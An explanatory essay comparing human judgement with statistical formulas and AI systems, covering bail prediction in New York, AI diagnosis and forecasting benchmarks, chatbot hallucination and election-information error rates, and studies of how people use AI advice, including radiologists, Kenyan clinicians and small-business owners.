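A formula applies the same weights to every case, so it gives identical cases identical answers and has no noise.

Suppose an admissions tutor predicts students' first-year marks from their school grades and a test. She weighs the two sensibly on average, but her mood and the order of the files shift her predictions by about 9 marks in either direction. Even the best possible use of grades and test scores would miss by about 12 marks, because marks also depend on things that nobody can foresee. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, their squares add up:

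tutor's squared error = 12² + 9² = 144 + 81 = 225

Her typical error is therefore 15 marks, the square root of 225. A formula that applied her own average weights to the same facts would do better, with a squared error of 144 and a typical error of 12 marks.

The weights do not have to be precise either. *Psychological AI* describes select-regress-and-round, a method for predicting whether defendants will return to court. An analyst picks a few useful facts, uses past cases to fit a weight for each, and rounds the weights to simple numbers. Rounding can improve predictions of new cases, because exact weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them. It also makes the score easy enough for a judge to add up by hand.

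Consistency does not remove bias. If the tutor underrates students from a certain school, a formula that copies her judgements will underrate them every time. A formula fitted to the students' real marks would correct that mistake, but it would reproduce any bias in the marking.

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula predicts, correctly on average, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday night. Somebody who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But people see such exceptions too often. If half of the exceptions they see are imaginary, overruling the formula gains them little or nothing.

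### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known modern comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The decision therefore depended on a prediction, and court records show whether the released defendants returned.

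The researchers had records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on part of the data to predict missed court dates from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, leaving out race and sex. Then they tested it on defendants who were not in the training data.

Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 736, and about 112 of those missed a court date. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could release the same number and cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent, to about 84. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people, about 153 instead of 264, with no increase in missed dates.

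Judges made their clearest mistakes with the defendants who looked most dangerous on paper. They released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released missed court. In a later paper, Mullainathan describes judges who release many high-risk people and jail low-risk ones, and who treat similar cases differently from one day to the next.

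The researchers in the bail study tested for that second fault, noise, by training another algorithm to predict what judges would decide and then using its predictions to choose whom to release. The algorithm did better than the judges it imitated, much as a copy of the admissions tutor's weights would do better than the tutor. Other things judges noticed in the courtroom, such as a defendant's manner, seem to have made their decisions worse on balance.

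#### Missing outcomes

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions being studied also determine which outcomes anyone can see.

Having outcome data only for released defendants could make the algorithm look better than it is. Suppose judges jail young defendants who arrive drunk and release those who arrive sober, and the records don't mention drink. The data on released young people would then cover only the sober ones. An algorithm trained on these data would rate all young defendants as safe and recommend releasing the drunk ones too.

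The headline estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. To check the result without that assumption, Kleinberg and colleagues used the differences between lenient and strict judges. Court schedules, not the facts of the case, largely determine which judge a defendant gets, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. An invented example shows how the check works:

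1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court.
2. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court.
3. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and picks the 10 riskiest to jail.
4. Seven of those 10 did in fact miss court. That leaves 80 people released, of whom 11 missed court.

The algorithm has now released as many people as the strict judge, with 11 missed court dates compared with the judge's 14. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done if released. The algorithm also chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did in the real data.

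The check can show which released defendants a judge should have jailed, but not what defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would do if released. The estimate that jailing could fall by two fifths therefore depends more on the assumption about similar records than the estimate for missed court dates does.

#### Aims that the algorithm does not score

A judge may release a man so he can keep his job, even though he is likely to miss court, or jail a woman with a good attendance record because she might hurt a witness. An algorithm scored only on missed court dates would count both decisions as mistakes.

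Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these other aims and found that the algorithm could also reduce rearrests for every category of crime, including violent crime, while jailing a smaller share of black and Hispanic defendants. So the judges weren't simply accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less violence or more racial equality. But the data contained nothing about defendants' jobs or children, so some of the judges' apparent errors may have been mercy. Mercy can't easily explain why a model of the judges' own habits did better than the judges, unless the judges based that mercy on facts missing from the records.

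### When people keep up with the algorithm

People have done better against machines in other studies of criminal justice. In a 2018 experiment, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked laypeople to predict which defendants would reoffend. *Psychological AI* points out that the commercial risk tool COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information, predicted no better than these poorly paid online workers, who had little or no experience of the task.

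Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result. But when they tried three other datasets, algorithms predicted better than people. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each prediction whether they had been right. Algorithms also predicted better when both they and the participants had a fuller list of risk factors.

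Judges rarely get such feedback. They learn the result of a bail decision months later, if at all. The experiment in which people kept up therefore gave them an advantage that judges don't have in court, similar to the one umpires get from their reports. The algorithm also made better use of the extra facts about the defendant than people did, though people might have been expected to benefit most from them.

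### Diagnosis by language models

Somebody has to choose the facts for a formula and enter them. A language model can read a patient's notes and decide what to ask next, so researchers can compare it with a doctor on more of the job.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises. The doctor or machine started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 model, was right in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for the 21 practising doctors, and it spent less on tests than they did.

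The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few would do with a baffling patient. They were also generalists, and the journal selects unusual cases. The experiment does not show whether the machine would order needless tests for the many patients who have only a cold. Still, a gap of 60 percentage points is very large, and newer models would probably do better than o3, which dates from 2025.

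### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because nobody can look up the answers in advance. The website Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments with questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in the next quarter. It pits teams of its best human forecasters against bots, programs that use language models to gather news and estimate probabilities.

The professionals used to beat the bots easily. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost.

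| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 93 times in 100. This does not prove the teams are equal, because scores vary so much between questions that the test could miss a modest difference.

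Each team had ten members, and the bot team consisted of the ten best-performing bots. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points per question. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, though people held only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring. An ordinary chatbot is unlikely to predict the future as accurately as the best specialised bots.

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A month before the end, a bot called laertes was already in first place, according to the leaderboard in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, a skilled human forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, and now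 thinks they are close. (He has since worked with a company that makes forecasting bots.)

Persistence helps in the cup, because forecasters collect points over many questions and a bot can keep answering without tiring. In the summer 2025 cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551. *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that only 51 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 37th among those 51. The contest between professional and bot teams compares skill more fairly, and it ended in a tie.

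#### Copying the market

A second set of results comes from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters were ahead, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 against 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

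Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects the crowd's estimate of the probability. ForecastBench gives forecasters that price, so a program could score well by copying it, with no judgement of its own. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster had done better than the price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Among those with enough finished market questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because, in 527 tests at the one-in-twenty level, about 26 forecasters who were no better than the price would seem to beat it by luck.

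The superforecasters' median forecast did not clearly beat the market price either. So on the market questions, the best bot and the best people are both about as good as the market, and these questions cannot show which would do better without that price.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the difference matters when markets overreact. In one episode it describes, superforecasters barely changed their forecast because the US central bank had given no signal, and they were right. A bot tied to market prices would have changed its forecast with the market. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, and it concedes that its own comparisons with language models cover few cases. The large human leads it cites at Metaculus had almost vanished by the spring of 2026, but its objection to the market questions still holds.

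### Guessing and wrong answers

A good adviser knows when to say "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this in AI models with factual questions on many subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

The rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the highest effort setting and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis had reported 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Yet only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. Answering many questions correctly is evidently a separate ability from recognising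 the limits of one's knowledge, in machines as in people.

A rate of 59 per cent means that a model guesses at 59 per cent of the questions whose answers it does not know, not that 59 per cent of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. Model A knows 60 of the answers and guesses at 59 per cent of the rest, while Model B knows 50 and guesses at 4 per cent of the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
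|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 24 | 2 |
| Declined to answer | 16 | 48 |
| **Wrong answers as a share of answers given** | **29%** | **4%** |

Model A knows more, but a person who can't check the answers may be better off with Model B.

Chatbots can give inaccurate or outdated answers even when they search the web, as their answers about the American elections of November 2026 showed. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services on questions that voters commonly ask. The 151,872 answers had an average of about ten citations each, based on the totals in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit also found large differences between answers in English and in Spanish.

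In October, 13.9 per cent of seven AI services' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In 5.9 per cent of answers, the mistake could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven services answered equally many questions, the other four were wrong about 7 per cent of the time. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit that ran the test says it got similar results on the ordinary website.

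Other tests found higher error rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates of up to 48 per cent. The figures are hard to compare because an incomplete answer is a milder fault than a false one.

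These figures show that chatbots are unreliable at this task, but not whether they are worse than the advice people would otherwise have used, because none of the figures includes a comparison with people. A voter who asks a neighbour about the registration deadline may also get a wrong answer, and nobody has measured how often.

### Which tasks favour the machine

Machines do best when the task has a clear outcome they can learn from, such as whether a defendant returns to court. Sentencing has no such outcome, because past cases don't show which sentence was just. A formula could still stop two federal judges from giving the same offender sentences that differ by four years. Choosing a candidate has no such outcome either, yet four of the five chatbots that NPR pressed for advice listed people to vote for.

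Machines also do better when there are many past cases to learn from, and a statistical formula can hardly do without them. The algorithm in New York learned from hundreds of thousands of defendants. Language models depend less on a long record of the same decision, because they can draw on what people have written about similar ones. That is probably why they can now match professionals on questions about events without precedent. When a question comes with a market price, though, some of their accuracy is due to the people who set that price.

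The past cases also have to resemble the new ones. In 2020, New York stopped judges from setting bail for most minor charges. They now decide about a different mix of people from those arrested between 2008 and 2013, so an algorithm trained on the old cases could make mistakes without any sign of it in its scores. Voting rules change too, and an AI could give outdated answers based on pages about the last election that are still online.

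Many everyday decisions are only partly suited to a machine. A machine can work out which of two pensions has the lower fees and estimate how much each is likely to pay. But how much risk to accept for a higher pension depends on what the person wants from retirement, which they have to tell the machine.

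## Whether people decide better with AI advice

Researchers test whether AI advice helps people decide by comparing up to three results on the same task: how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do when they see the AI's answer before deciding. The advice has helped if people do better with it than without it. If they also do better than the AI alone, the result is called complementarity.

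The right comparison depends on who is allowed to decide. A court needs a human judge, so the comparison there is between judges with AI advice and judges without it. Where the AI could decide alone, the comparison is between a person with AI advice and the AI alone. If the person does worse, involving them costs more and leads to worse decisions.

### Rescued cases and spoiled cases

Suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases. When it is right, the aided person ends up right in a share *a* of cases. When it is wrong, the aided person ends up right in a share *r*. Then:

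accuracy of the aided person = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Take somebody who gets 70 per cent right alone and has an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. With the AI's advice, they end up right in 90 per cent of the cases where the AI is right and 30 per cent of those where it is wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

With AI advice, the person scores 78 per cent, compared with 70 alone and 80 for the AI alone. In every 100 cases, the aided person gets 8 wrong that the AI had right and corrects only 6 of the AI's mistakes.

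The aided person beats the AI if p·a + (1 − p)·r is greater than p. Subtracting p·a from both sides gives the condition for complementarity:

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a)

The left side is the share of cases rescued, and the right side is the share spoiled. The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to rescue and more right answers to spoil. In the table, *a* is 90 per cent throughout, and *r* is 30 per cent in the second column.

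| AI alone | Aided person | Share of the AI's mistakes the person must put right to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | more than 23% |
| 80% | 78% | more than 40% |
| 90% | 84% | more than 90% |
| 95% | 87% | impossible |

If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a person who corrects 30 per cent of its mistakes will be right more often than the AI only if they keep more than 98.4 per cent of its right answers. People would not behave the same way with every AI. They might learn to trust a more accurate one, which would raise *a*, but its few remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, which would lower *r*.

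Someone who copies every answer from the AI is exactly as accurate as the AI, so they can only do better by overruling it and being right. In a yes-or-no task, they have to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it.

### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It converted the results into standard deviations to combine tests scored in different ways. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put the average aided person ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

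The shortfall came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, such as whether a review was fake, and judgement mostly means tasks of this kind. In these tasks, people aided by AI scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above it, but that lead is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was too large to put down to chance.

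Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered more. When people did better than the AI, people with AI advice beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI did better, people with its advice fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. One study in the analysis found both outcomes on different tasks, with the same design and the same AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Aided people |
|---|---|---|---|
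| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI made 27 mistakes in every 100 pictures, and people corrected at least 17 of them. In the review task, people changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, complementarity is most likely on tasks where people need the least help, and it should become rarer as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

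Those experiments mostly predate chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for the studies, found 420 papers, read them and extracted the numbers. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

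The second figure is based on far less evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Gains over people alone were also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The gains include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so they are not all gains in judgement. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

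The estimated shortfall grew from 0.23 to 0.35, but the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap. Even a real increase could come from better AI rather than from people using advice less well. In the first table, the aided person's accuracy rises from 78 to 87 per cent as the AI's rises from 80 to 95, yet the gap between them widens from 2 points to 8.

### Radiologists

Studies of professionals doing their own work have found smaller benefits than these averages suggest. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess old chest X-rays, some through companies that read scans for American hospitals and others from a Vietnamese hospital group. For some cases the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both.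 The researchers scored each answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. Their own estimates did move about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The advice improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. It also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

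Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 70 per cent, and the AI also gives 70. If they had used separate evidence, the combined chance would be about 84 per cent. But if both are reacting to the same shadow, it is still 70, and a radiologist who raises it to 84 has counted the shadow twice. According to the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight could never make a radiologist do worse than with no advice, so the double counting must explain the harm.

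The X-rays were old, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. But carelessness is unlikely to explain the result, because the participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays. The participants were also familiar with the AI, having studied 50 examples of its output beforehand.

Clinical history, which the AI was not given, brought the radiologists' estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists' opinion. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how accurate an ideal reader would be who combined each radiologist's estimate with the AI's in the best way. They measured accuracy by how often a reader rates a diseased patient as more likely to be ill than a healthy one. The AI did this 85 per cent of the time and the ideal reader 88 per cent. So the combination could have been more accurate than either alone, but the radiologists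 did not achieve this. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine their own estimates correctly with the AI's, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

Pooling people's and AI's answers afterwards can avoid the problem, since nobody has to weigh the advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, in which groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either people or AI alone. People and AI made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

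### Clinics in Nairobi

In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship do much of the work of family doctors. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to open a red warning before going on but can reject its advice.

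One officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh through the stethoscope when examining a baby, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited the tool, telling a reporter, "That's something I would have missed on any other day" (Michigan Public, 2026).

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared clinical officers with and without an AI tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. This is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. Of the patients treated with the tool, 3.8 per cent later said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers work for Penda or OpenAI.

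In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without it.

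In those raw figures, patients did slightly better without the tool, but the two groups were spread differently across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 per cent of the AI group and 9 per cent of the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

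The trial therefore rules out a large benefit to patients in the first two weeks, but not a small one. If the tool cut treatment failures by 16 per cent, as it did diagnostic errors in the earlier study, it would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, which a trial of this size could easily miss. Nearly all the patients got better with or without the tool, so there was little room for improvement. The trial is also a poor test of whether the tool helps patients by catching rare problems, such as a heart defect, because the researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to measure modest effects on deaths and hospital stays.

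The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. In the formula, *a* was low because the officers often didn't follow the AI's advice, even though it was usually right.

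Some of that may be sensible, since an officer knows things that aren't in the notes, such as whether a patient can afford a test. But such knowledge is unlikely to account for all of the reviewers' verdict, which suggests that a better model alone would not have helped these patients much.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Many American courts give judges a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the score comes with a recommendation to release or detain. The decisions they studied date from October 2016 onwards, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

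A judge who jails more people will see fewer missed court dates and new arrests, even if she chooses them badly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. As in the New York study, they faced the selective labels problem, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. They addressed it by comparing judges who see similar defendants. Suppose that among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80 per cent see 10 per cent of them get into trouble, and judges who release 90 per cent see 11 per cent. If that trend continues, about 12 per cent would get into trouble if everybody below that score were released, as the algorithm would do.

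Judges raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, by overruling the algorithm. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm would have. Nearly 70 per cent of them overruled it no more accurately than by picking defendants at random.

The other tenth of judges beat the algorithm, even after the researchers allowed for luck. They were similar to the rest in experience and politics, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often, but made better use of facts it did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

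This is strong evidence that most of these judges fell short of complementarity. It doesn't show whether the score helped them. They might have done even worse without it, but the study doesn't compare the same judges' decisions with and without the score.

Following algorithmic advice more often does not guarantee better results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

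### Small businesses in Kenya

A risk score is an answer to one narrow question, but someone running a business has to decide which question to ask and then which of many suggestions to act on. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI advice helps with these decisions.

Researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to get a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other 318 to get a written business guide. The assistant answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The researchers asked about sales and profits three times before handing out the assistant and four times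 afterwards, and 97 per cent of owners completed all four later surveys.

On average, the assistant made no detectable difference to sales and profits. But the researchers had planned in advance to compare businesses that were performing above the median at the start with those performing below it. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made the weaker businesses do nearly 10 per cent worse and the stronger ones perhaps more than 15 per cent better.

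The weaker group's loss is better established than the stronger group's gain. After Otis and colleagues correct for having run several tests, in their online appendix, a loss that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 if the assistant had no effect, and a gain that large about 9 times in 100. The figures also depend on owners' own reports of their takings, which may be inaccurate, though errors would have to differ between the groups to produce this pattern.

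#### Same advice, different choices

Strong and weak owners used the assistant in much the same way. They sent similar numbers of messages, about 17 on average, on similar subjects. A program trained to tell strong owners from weak ones by their questions was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and it did no better with the assistant's answers. Both groups also changed their businesses in ways that reflected the advice.

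The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and strong and weak owners took up different ones. Among weak owners without the assistant, 39 per cent mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Strong owners with the assistant were more likely to describe changes that suited their own business. One found an alternative power source for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

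Advice to cut prices can easily ruin a shop, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose a shop buys flour at 80 shillings a bag and sells 100 bags a month at 100 shillings each, for a monthly profit of 2,000 shillings. If the owner cuts the price by 10 per cent, the profit on each bag halves, and the shop has to sell 200 bags to make the same profit. Whether it can sell that many depends on its location, competitors and customers. The owner knows about these, but an AI assistant has no information about them unless the owner mentions them.

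One set of suggestions can help some people and harm others. Suppose half of the assistant's suggestions would raise profits by 10 per cent and the other half would lower them by 10 per cent. An owner who picks a good one three times in four gains 5 per cent on average, while an owner who picks a bad one three times in four loses 5 per cent. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of owner, the average effect is zero, even though the advice has changed everyone's results.

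Earlier experiments with generative AI found the opposite, that the weakest workers gained most. Those experiments mostly gave people well-defined tasks, such as writing a press release or answering a customer. Otis and colleagues argue that the AI's suggestions on such tasks tend to be all useful or all harmful, so it matters less which ones a person picks. A weak writer can copy a good draft, but a weak shopkeeper given 20 business ideas still has to choose one.

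#### Can advice replace judgement?

The Kenyan results suggest that AI advice cannot make up for poor judgement on open-ended problems, because choosing which advice to follow also takes judgement. If people's judgement has declined, such advice might be least useful to the people whose judgement has declined most, and could even leave them worse off than no advice. *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, points out that small firms in poorer countries also have less money to absorb a mistake.

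Otis and colleagues sorted owners by their takings, which are only a rough guide to judgement. A business may do well because of its location or its owner's family money. Its owner may have had the cash to buy gaming accessories, while a poorer owner with equally good judgement could afford only to change prices. The analysis of what owners chose was exploratory, and it cannot fully separate choosing good advice from being able to carry it out. To separate the two, researchers would have to score owners' judgement before giving them the assistant, then compare owners who had the same amount of money to spend.

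The assistant also used an early model, GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. A newer model might prompt the owner for the shop's costs before suggesting a discount. Its suggestions would then be better overall, and the owner would have fewer bad ones to reject. This would help weak owners most if bad suggestions had harmed them, and much less if they had lacked the money to act on good ones.

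## Over-reliance on AI advice

The clinical officers in Nairobi often rejected correct warnings, which researchers call under-reliance. Over-reliance is the opposite mistake of following AI advice when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

Counting how often people follow advice does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and two people each follow it 86 times. If the first person rejects 14 wrong answers and the second rejects 14 correct ones, the first gets 94 questions right and the second gets 66.

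| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 |
| Eli | 80 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 94 |

Reliance also differs from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is what people do. A nurse may distrust a program and still rely on it because her hospital requires her to. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for their own answer, then showed them the AI's and let them change their minds. Without that first answer, a researcher can't tell whether somebody followed the advice or already agreed with it.

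### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how much a piece of advice changed it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a builder expects a job to take 40 days, an AI estimates 60, and the builder settles on 55. The builder has moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

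A high weight is not an error in itself, because the best weight depends on who is more accurate. If neither the builder nor the AI is biased and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is:

builder's squared error / (builder's squared error + AI's squared error)

If the builder is typically off by 20 days and the AI by 10, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. A weight of 0.75 is slightly too low, but it would still cut the builder's typical error to about 9 days. If the builder were typically off by 10 days and the AI by 20, the best weight would be only 0.2, and a weight of 0.75 would raise the builder's typical error from 10 days to about 15.

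*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites research finding that people usually move only about a third of the way towards somebody else's advice. A builder who did that with the more accurate AI would still be off by about 14 days. The older research on advice therefore suggests that people would rely too little on a good AI.

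### Automation bias

Studies of pilots suggested the opposite. Aviation researchers coined the term "automation bias" for the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence and to stop checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong instruction, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning.

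*Check the box!*, another paper on hiring, describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone.

Over-reliance can come from a heavy workload as well as from carelessness. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that people become complacent about a machine when they are doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete for their attention. Somebody with too much to watch may sensibly spend less time on the part that rarely fails, but may then miss a failure when it happens.

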